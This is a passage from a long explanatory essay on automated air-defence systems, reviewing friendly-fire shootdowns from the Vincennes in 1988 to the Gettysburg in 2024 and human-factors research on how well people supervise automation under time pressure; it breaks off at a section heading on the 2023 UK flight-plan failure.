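Aegis also gives advice. Calabrese said newer software shows operators probabilities or reasons for its selections, so they can decide whether to veto a selection. This helps only if they have time to read the explanation. An officer with 15 seconds for each missile might notice that the computer based its identification on a missing IFF reply, but an officer with 2 seconds can do little more than accept the advice.

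Software that is only meant to advise can lead a ship to fire when no person has to approve the shot. Suppose a learned filter mistakes a flock of birds for a low, fast object. In Semi-Auto, an operator sees a doubtful track on a screen and may recognise it as false. In Auto-Special, the same track can meet the conditions of a doctrine statement, and the ship fires. The filter cannot launch anything itself, and the firing rule is still the one the captain approved, but the rule now depends on measurements processed by software whose mistakes are harder to predict. A crew that adds machine learning to its radar would therefore need to retest its old doctrine statements, even if their wording is unchanged.

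## What has gone wrong with fast air defences?

Fast air defences have shot down airliners and friendly aircraft several times since the 1980s. In the best-documented accidents, a person usually gave the order to fire and often had a minute or more to decide, so lack of time explains only some of them.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The US cruiser Vincennes, an early Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus A300 was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai while Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded.

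The airliner took off at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late, from a joint civil and military airport. Vincennes detected it 47 nautical miles away. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable but missed the listing. He also reported an IFF reply associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the recordings contain only a civil code. The IFF equipment picked up replies from a distance that the operator set by hand. Investigators thought he had probably left it set to the distance of the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have replied.

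Others in the combat centre began calling the aircraft an F-14 too. Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire if it came within 20 nautical miles, then waited until it was about 10 away. American ships radioed repeated warnings, most of them on a military emergency frequency that the airliner could not receive. In the last minute or so, sailors called out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Rogers authorised the shot, and two missiles hit the airliner less than eight minutes after take-off. He had made the decision 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat.

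| At launch | Aegis recording | Reports in the combat centre |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 ft | About 7,800 ft |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | Civil code | Civil code and a military one |

The airliner had climbed at an average of about 1,600 feet a minute, so two altitude readings 15 seconds apart would have differed by about 400 feet. But the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator had to read successive numbers from a small display and work out the trend while the ship turned hard and fired its guns. Fogarty concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, because sailors who expected an attack interpreted the numbers to match.

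Kristen Dotterway offered another explanation in a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Vincennes and another ship had given the airliner different track numbers. When the data link merged the tracks, it kept the other ship's number, and Vincennes's original number went to a distant US attack jet that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have got the attack jet's data instead of the airliner's. If she is right, the equipment helped to cause an error that the official account attributes almost entirely to people.

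The captain of the frigate Sides, which was nearby but not in the gun battle, had access to the same shared tracks and judged that the aircraft was not a threat. Rogers knew the danger of waiting too long. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate Stark with two missiles in the Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Stark, with its Phalanx on standby, had not fired a shot in its own defence.

The Pentagon disciplined no one over flight 655. The investigators recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query follow whichever track the operator had selected. The Navy also began a research programme on decisions under stress.

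### Two Patriot shootdowns, March and April 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's mobile air defence missile system, Patriot, made a different kind of error when its computer misidentified what was in the sky. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the two shootdowns that resulted. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have had little need to avoid friendly aircraft at that height, but Patriot works much lower, among airliners and returning jets. The Army at first told crews not to use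 the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to approve each step.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found the criteria for this class too broad. The criteria had to cover many models of missile, and a jet descending towards the battery could also meet them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) query, probably because of a power failure its crew could not see. The battery could not easily compare its picture of the airspace with other units' because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

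The Patriot crew had about a minute. They believed a missile was heading for their radar, and the rules let them fire in self-defence. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, since the Tornado's path was about to change. But waiting would have been the wrong choice against a real anti-radiation missile.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready, which gave people a chance to check each target again.

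The precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered his batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, he only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own radar locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

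Because of standby, "ready" had in effect become the order to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch, when the board thought there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says the crews in both cases did what the Army had trained them to do. In 2005 a Defense Science Board task force reached a similar view of the training, finding that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software.

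The US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This reduced the danger to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that it was lucky no more ballistic missiles came. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017. The Army also added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but did not make training much longer.

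### The Phalanx mishaps

On 25 February 1991, Iraqi forces fired anti-ship missiles towards the US battleship Missouri, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot one down. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate Jarrett was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away, but no one was seriously hurt. Automatic mode was a reasonable setting for a missile attack, but the gun's motion test could not distinguish an attacker from another ship's decoy.

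In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific when it shot down the US Navy A-6 attack jet that was towing the target on a long cable. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that Yugiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's range. Once cleared to fire, the gun could select either the jet or the towed target.

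During a similar exercise off the US east coast in 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, and Air Force Times has described it in detail.

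Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a finding that the cruiser and the group had operated together on only 7 of the previous 45 days. Gettysburg had entered the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the shootdown, and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen from which the carrier's aircraft were returning. The air defence commander had not fully approved the air defence plan for that night, and the plan did not reach every unit.

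| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The carrier launches the strikes |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data network is down |
| During the night | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders move strike jets to air defence |
| As the jets return | A new watch takes over in Gettysburg's combat centre |
| Shortly before the shots | Gettysburg reduces its radar coverage to land a helicopter |
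| 23:25 to 23:26 | Gettysburg fires at two jets, about a minute apart |
| Next five minutes | The carrier group's watch officer gives no cease-fire order |

Gettysburg's captain was surprised to learn that strike jets were now flying air defence, and called his superiors to object. The change made it harder to know which aircraft were still in the air. The group had also been fighting off a real attack. According to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and there were reports of more drones.

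Several systems that could have identified the jets were not working properly. Link 16 lets ships and aircraft share their positions and identities automatically, but Gettysburg had repeatedly lost its connection in the previous hours and days. Its IFF equipment also intermittently showed old replies, failed to display Mode 5 (the encrypted military reply), or failed to match a reply to the right track. An E-2D radar aircraft was overhead to give the ships a wider view, but its radar had problems too.

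According to The Washington Times (2025), the sailors who had just come on watch did not know about the IFF fault, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown. An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose a contact near the carrier is 20 times as likely to be a friendly aircraft as a missile, and missiles never send a friendly reply. If the IFF equipment fails to identify 1% of friendly aircraft, a contact without a reply has an 83% chance of being a missile. If it fails to identify 30% of them, the chance is only 14%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an attack when it is fairly weak evidence.

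The team also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Once the helicopter was aboard and the radar was back to full coverage, the team identified the jets as anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

The first jet's crew were watching Gettysburg and initially thought the missile was meant for a drone. They ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew saw the explosion, then another missile coming at them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and was about to eject when the missile's motor burned out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

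People elsewhere in the carrier group had evidence that the cruiser was wrong. At 23:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed that a display showed friendly symbols in place of a supposed cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the group's admiral, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire. That was about five times as long as the interval between the two shots. The investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

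They also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, but did not speak up forcefully enough. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and concluded that he had lost a clear picture of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. They did not blame him alone, because the decision followed from earlier events, some beyond his control, and other people at several levels could have prevented it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he himself had failed to judge how much risk had built up in the group.

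It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the IFF and Link 16 faults, which feature prominently in the full investigation.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave the equipment much more weight in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote that Aegis automatically queries a target before a shot and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. By his account, one operator had received such a reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar track. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message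 got stuck in the ship's computer. Eyer said the software had known faults that could hold up both kinds of message and Link 16 identity reports, and that no one had told the crew about them.

He wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, so the details are uncertain. His main point has since gained support from a Navy officer, who told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Still, Gettysburg's sailors had seen the IFF fail often enough to know not to rely on it, even if nobody had explained why. A warning at the handover would have been enough to make the new watch trust a missing reply less.

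The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. In December 2025 officials said that the software repairs were still in progress and that they had held people accountable, but would not say whom or how. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes an ordinary handover by the captain, Justin Hodges, on 30 January 2025, almost two years after he took command. Eyer also wrote that the Navy had not fired him, although Air Force Times reports that he "was relieved", which can sound like a dismissal.

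### Kuwait, March 2026

Mistaken shootdowns can happen without an automatic launcher. Early on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and said the cause was under investigation (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026).

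"Air defences" could mean ground-based missiles or fighters. The day after the incident, people familiar with it told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, and that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). A former US fighter pilot thought the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Both accounts are informed speculation rather than official findings.

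If a fighter pilot did fire, the pilot chose the targets and launched the missiles. The former pilot expected anyone in that position to query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there was no friendly reply, to identify it by eye. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. One similarity to the conditions on Gettysburg was that Kuwait was under attack from missiles and drones. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers there the day before.

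### Sorting the causes

The table separates the causes. "Main" marks what seems to have contributed most, which is partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Wrong classification by machine | Error by people | Wrong settings | Failed links or IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | No | Main | Part | Disputed |
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Main | No | Part | No |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Part | Main | No | No |
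| Tornado, 2003 | Main | Part | Part | Part |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Main | Part | Main | No |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not established | Main | No | Main |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Suspected | Not established | Not established |

The clearest example of a wrong setting comes from the Iranian missile unit that shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher without realigning it properly, which put its bearings out by 107 degrees. The airliner had just left Tehran's main airport, but because of this error it seemed to be coming from somewhere else. The operator could not get through to his command centre and fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, criticised the report for offering too little evidence.

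Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that automation has left air defence operators with a role that is small but impossibly complex, so that human control often exists in name only. Their reasons include speed, the complexity of the task and the demands on operators, and their supporting cases include flight 752 and flight 655.

Speed explains some of the cases better than others. No one could have examined the chaff cloud before Jarrett's gun fired. But the captain of Vincennes had minutes, and Gettysburg's investigators found that there was enough time to prevent the mistake. Both captains lacked an accurate picture of the sky. Bode and Watts also say that operators must understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the computer's conclusions. The director who brought the launchers to ready did not understand how the system worked,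 regardless of how much time he had.

More automation would have helped in one of the two Aegis cases and probably not in the other. Montgomery argues that autonomous systems could spare more civilians, particularly when time is short and people are likely to misjudge an ambiguous situation. The Vincennes case supports her argument, because software that applied a simple rule to the recorded data, such as never firing automatically at a climbing aircraft with a civil code, would have spared flight 655. On Gettysburg, software that treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility would have repeated the crew's mistake, because it would have relied on the same faulty data.

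These failures need different remedies. Showing altitude on a large screen can stop a crew from misreading it, but doesn't help with a false track. A second source of information can reveal a false track, unless that source has also failed. Requiring permission from a higher headquarters to fire protects friendly jets but leaves the unit exposed to a fast missile.

### What the public record leaves out

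These cases cannot show how often fast air defences make mistakes, because accidents that destroy an aircraft lead to investigations, while correct decisions to hold fire mostly leave no public record.

Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on what the two mistaken shootdowns are compared with. Hawley counts them among 11 engagements, an error rate of 18%. With so few engagements, that is statistically compatible with a long-run rate from about 2% to 52%. The Defense Science Board compared the same losses with 41,000 coalition sorties, or one aircraft lost for every 20,500 sorties. It added that Patriot units had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault would be expected to destroy one eventually. The rate per engagement is more useful for judging how likely Patriot is to be wrong when it fires, and the rate per sortie for judging the danger to a pilot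 on one flight.

Near misses seldom become public. The first US announcement about Gettysburg mentioned only the jet the ship had shot down. The missile that missed and the third jet the crew targeted appeared in the official account almost a year later. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of Patriot close calls in the 1991 war, and says errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when a test departed from its script. If such errors are common in tests, the problem arises more often than two shootdowns suggest.

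The public record also lacks successful defences. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times by the night of Gettysburg's mistake, but the Navy has not published a list of the contacts its crews examined and correctly left alone. Without that list and the Aegis setting in use each time, nobody outside the Navy can compare the error rates of automatic firing and firing on a person's order.

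A list of mistaken shootdowns also leaves out cases in which a crew failed to fire in time, as on USS Stark, where 37 sailors died. Firing rules based only on the cases in the table would make a warship hold fire too often.

Hindsight also biases investigators. Once they know that the target was a friendly jet, the clues that pointed to one look more important than they did at the time, and the clues that pointed to a missile look weaker. The recordings from Vincennes limit this bias because they show what the radar measured, but they cannot show what a sailor noticed on a crowded screen. The Navy also blacked out many of the conclusions in the public version of the Gettysburg report.

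## Can a supervisor correct the machine in time?

The captain of the Vincennes had several minutes and still misjudged the aircraft, so it is hard to tell from accidents alone whether people need more time or better information. Experiments can separate the two because researchers control how much time each person has and what they see. But most of the people tested were drivers, pilots or students, and few served on missile crews.

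### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave the rest to the operators, who typically have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally. Bainbridge also observed that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly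 has to take over lacks that feel, and the watch that came on duty on Gettysburg shortly before the shootdown had little time to develop it.

Monitoring is also difficult. Citing Norman Mackworth's research, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" to keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move in steps around a dial for two hours and reported occasional double steps. They missed more after the first half hour but still caught most, so "impossible" is too strong. But the double steps came every few minutes, while a reliable machine may run for months without a fault.

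Her most serious objection is that operators can't verify a computer's decisions as they happen, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria. Operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

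Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process, for example a chemical plant. Navies don't have this option when the danger comes from an opponent's supersonic missiles. For slightly slower failures, operators can gain time by practising a response on a realistic simulator until it needs little thought, as airline pilots do with TCAS.

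### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, published the most widely used model of situation awareness in 1995. It has three levels:

1. Perception: noticing the relevant objects and their properties, such as a contact's altitude and speed.
2. Comprehension: understanding what these mean together, for example that the contact is an airliner climbing after take-off.
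3. Projection: anticipating what will happen next, for example that the airliner will pass overhead.

Each level depends on the one before it. A larger altitude display helps with perception, but an officer who reads the altitude correctly can still misunderstand what the aircraft is doing.

Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the participant what was on them and what was about to happen. Critics object that this partly tests memory, because a person may have used a piece of information correctly and forgotten it a moment later.

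### How long drivers need

Some self-driving cars ask the driver to take over when they meet a situation they can't handle. Researchers have measured how quickly drivers can do this, and their results now appear in arguments about weapons. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a five-second minimum for some decisions to fire. She writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness, and gain little after about seven. She names no study, but the numbers resemble results from Delft University of Technology.

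In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 young drivers animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's viewpoint. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. After each clip, the drivers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They were no better at judging the number of cars after 20 seconds than after 7. Their accuracy in placing the cars improved with viewing time up to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20.

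The participants did not have to drive or decide anything, so the seven-second figure describes how long people need to count cars. It is also imprecise, because no clip lasted between 3 and 7 seconds.

In a second experiment, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), 32 people watched similar clips, some of which ended with a stationary car in the participant's own lane. They also had to choose between steering left, steering right, only braking and doing nothing. Their decisions were poor after 1 second of viewing. With 3 to 9 seconds, they were right about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80% of the time when there was one. More time within this range made little difference, probably because the cars blocking an escape route only became apparent at the end of the clip.

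These times cover only viewing. Participants had up to 5 more seconds to answer and took 2.06 seconds on average, so someone who saw a 3-second clip needed about 5 seconds in total to reach a decision. That total doesn't include any time to steer.

People could also decide correctly without remembering the whole scene. In some clips they had to steer right because a car blocked the left lane. Among those who chose correctly, 31% did not place a car close by on the left when they reconstructed the scene. How well someone reconstructs a traffic scene therefore does not reliably predict whether they can act in it.

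Drivers take longer to notice hidden dangers. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, compared people who drove manually throughout with people who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, those who took over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a possible pedestrian as reliably as those who drove throughout.

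| Task | When extra time stopped helping much |
|---|---|
| Choose how to avoid a stationary car | 3 s of viewing, plus about 2 s to choose |
| Count the cars nearby | 7 s |
| Anticipate a hidden pedestrian | 8 s |
| Place the cars on a plan | 12 s |
| Judge the cars' relative speeds | Still improving at 20 s |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how soon drivers took over from automation. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.8 seconds, and the longest was for drivers given a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and if they had already done so in the same experiment. They took longer when holding a device or looking at something else.

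Drivers also take over more slowly when they are given more time. An earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds in studies that allowed 3 seconds, and 3.04 seconds in those that allowed 7. An average takeover time is therefore not the shortest time in which people can respond. A quick response doesn't mean the driver has understood the situation either, since people can brake before they know whether they should.

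Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take, so a system designed around the average would give many people too little time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. In one experiment it lists, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, where the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long upper tail, about one driver in twenty would need more than 5.7 seconds in heavy traffic.

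### Are trained crews faster?

Trained crews should react faster than these drivers because they have rehearsed, are usually already watching their displays, and have a ship's computer to calculate the speeds that drivers had to estimate by eye. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, compared with 2.72 seconds across the published experiments. The people in manufacturers' tests are typically trained drivers watching the road, which may explain much of the difference.

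In other ways the officer's task is harder. A stationary car ahead is obviously dangerous, but a symbol on a radar screen may represent a missile, an airliner or a false track. Drivers who are unsure can brake, and many participants did. An officer has no equally cautious option, because holding fire may lose the ship and firing may kill the people on an airliner.

The driving studies suggest that people can make a simple, practised choice about an obvious danger in a few seconds, but need much longer to work out how several objects are moving. They don't establish a threshold for weapons at three or seven seconds. Three seconds to veto a shot might be enough for an officer who hears "friendly aircraft" over the radio, but probably not for one who has to discover from the display that the target is friendly.

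### When people have time but trust the machine

In a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decisions, Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She therefore advised against high levels of automation in air traffic control and military command, where conditions change and decision aids can't be perfectly reliable.

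Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in 1999. Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid and some without. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events that the gauges showed but the aid failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of them. When the aid made a wrong recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

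Professional experience does not remove the effect. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was normal. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present, much as sailors on Vincennes reported a descent that the recordings do not show.

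In the 2005 study mentioned earlier, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman found that air traffic controllers detected more conflicts by hand than with an unreliable tool. They also found that when the tool worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. A controller's overall results can therefore improve even as the controller gets worse at catching the computer's mistakes.

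The harm done by a software mistake also depends on the kind of help the software gives. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman gave 18 people a simulated military task, matching enemy targets with friendly weapons. One version of the software only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. People decided faster with reliable software. When the software was usually right, its occasional mistakes did more harm if it recommended an action than if it only organised the information, perhaps because people without a recommendation still had to compare the options themselves.

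In a larger and more recent experiment, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and gave them advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is better evidence about how familiarity affects trust than about how often a trained crew would make a mistake.

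### Hawley's conclusions from Patriot

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought that during the minute of panic crews were trying to regain the situation awareness they had lost while the machine was working normally.

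He concluded that people are very poor at supervising automation and that expecting them to stay highly vigilant for long periods is unrealistic. More training would help, but he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this role. Simulators have limited value because skilled intervention matters most in extreme situations, which are the hardest to simulate.

Patriot training made this worse. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army judged them by whether they completed the steps correctly. They learned to follow procedures but not to recognise when a procedure no longer fitted the situation. Hawley called such operators "brittle", the word engineers use for software that fails outside expected conditions. The Army also moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

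Hawley wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US rules required "positive human control", but nobody had defined it clearly. In his experience, an organisation could claim to meet the requirement by having a "warm body" at the console. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Even an expert has limited control if they can only let the whole process run or stop it.

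He set out three requirements for using such systems prudently. Users must accept that the system can be wrong, and they must learn from experience when to trust it. Crews need extended hands-on practice with difficult cases. Developers need to test designs with expert users early enough to change them, because development is usually almost complete by the time the Army runs its formal tests.

These are an expert's judgements rather than experimental results, and the shootdowns drew more attention to Patriot's failures than to its successes. But Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode this way, before the events that seemed to prove him right. He also supports automation against large missile attacks, and warns that operators who distrust the machine too much may interfere when a fast response is needed.

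### Don't people catch errors?

People catch many errors. Controllers often act before a conflict alert sounds, and the captain of Sides correctly judged that flight 655 was not a threat. In the 2020 experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants chose to do nothing in only 18 of their 498 answers to clips with a hazard, so they recognised the need to act 96% of the time. They chose the correct action 78% of the time. The 96% figure may be more relevant to a supervisor who only has to press a stop button, because that supervisor doesn't need to choose between manoeuvres.

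The same participants also intervened unnecessarily, choosing to steer or brake in 29 of the 377 answers to clips without a hazard, or about 8%. If a weapon selected the wrong target in 1% of engagements and its supervisor made errors at these rates, then in 1,000 engagements the supervisor would stop almost all of the 10 wrong shots, but also about 79 of the 990 correct ones.

The crew can usually take a second look at a slow drone and still fire in time, but with a supersonic missile, the first unnecessary veto may lead to the loss of the ship. The supervisor's 96% is also optimistic, because the hazard in the clips was a stationary car directly ahead, whereas a computer that mistakes an airliner for an attacker shows the crew an attacker's symbol.

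### Too little time or too little evidence

A supervisor may have good evidence but too little time to use it, or plenty of time but no evidence beyond what the machine supplies. More time helps only in the first case. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but little information they could use to question the computer's classification.

Suppose a computer labels a track hostile, and such labels are right 95% of the time. A separate check returns "friendly" for 90% of friendly aircraft and 10% of hostile ones. If this check returns "friendly", the chance that the track is friendly rises from 5% to 32%. If a second, independent check of the same quality also returns "friendly", the chance rises to 81%. But if the second check only repeats data from the first, the chance stays at 32%, no matter how long an officer studies the two displays.

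Two screens fed by the same radar are therefore weaker evidence than a radar track and a pilot's voice on the radio. The computer can show an officer which data it used, but the officer can't tell whether those data are wrong without something to compare them with.

### What helps a supervisor

Knowing how often a source is wrong helps people decide how much to rely on it. In 2009 Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested 24 people with a simulated aid that could recognise friendly soldiers but reported everyone else as "unknown". The half who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. Telling an incoming watch about an IFF fault serves the same purpose.

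Showing the software's confidence level in each case can also help. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested 30 instructor pilots with a computer aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall accuracy, while the others also saw its confidence level as it changed. Pilots in the second group stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their response to the ice when that response did not work. The display can help only if the confidence figures are accurate and the pilot has time to read them.

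Practice with a machine that makes mistakes has a smaller effect. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not completely prevent them from following wrong advice. The mistakes need to occur in training because, as Bainbridge warned, deliberately making a system in use fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it.

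Supervisors also do better with fewer simultaneous decisions. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. With 16 missiles, operators' performance and situation awareness were significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance deteriorates once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. Even though the missiles were highly automated, there was still a limit to how many decisions one person could supervise.

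Cowen and Williams recommend showing the operator each step of the computer's decision and requiring the operator to criticise the decision and consider alternatives. They also want the operator to see when automation is compensating for a developing fault. Bainbridge had noted that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting its effects until it no longer can, so showing these corrections gives the operator earlier warning. Cowen and Williams offer no experimental results on whether their proposals reduce mistakes.

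Remedies can also create new work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which a computer aid worsened overall performance because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

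## What happens when the automation stops or meets an opponent's system?

Better displays and training help people supervise an automated system while it is running. They do little if the system stops and leaves more work than the people on duty can do, or if it reacts to an opponent's system whose rules the people supervising it have never seen.

### The UK flight-plan failure, 28 August 2023

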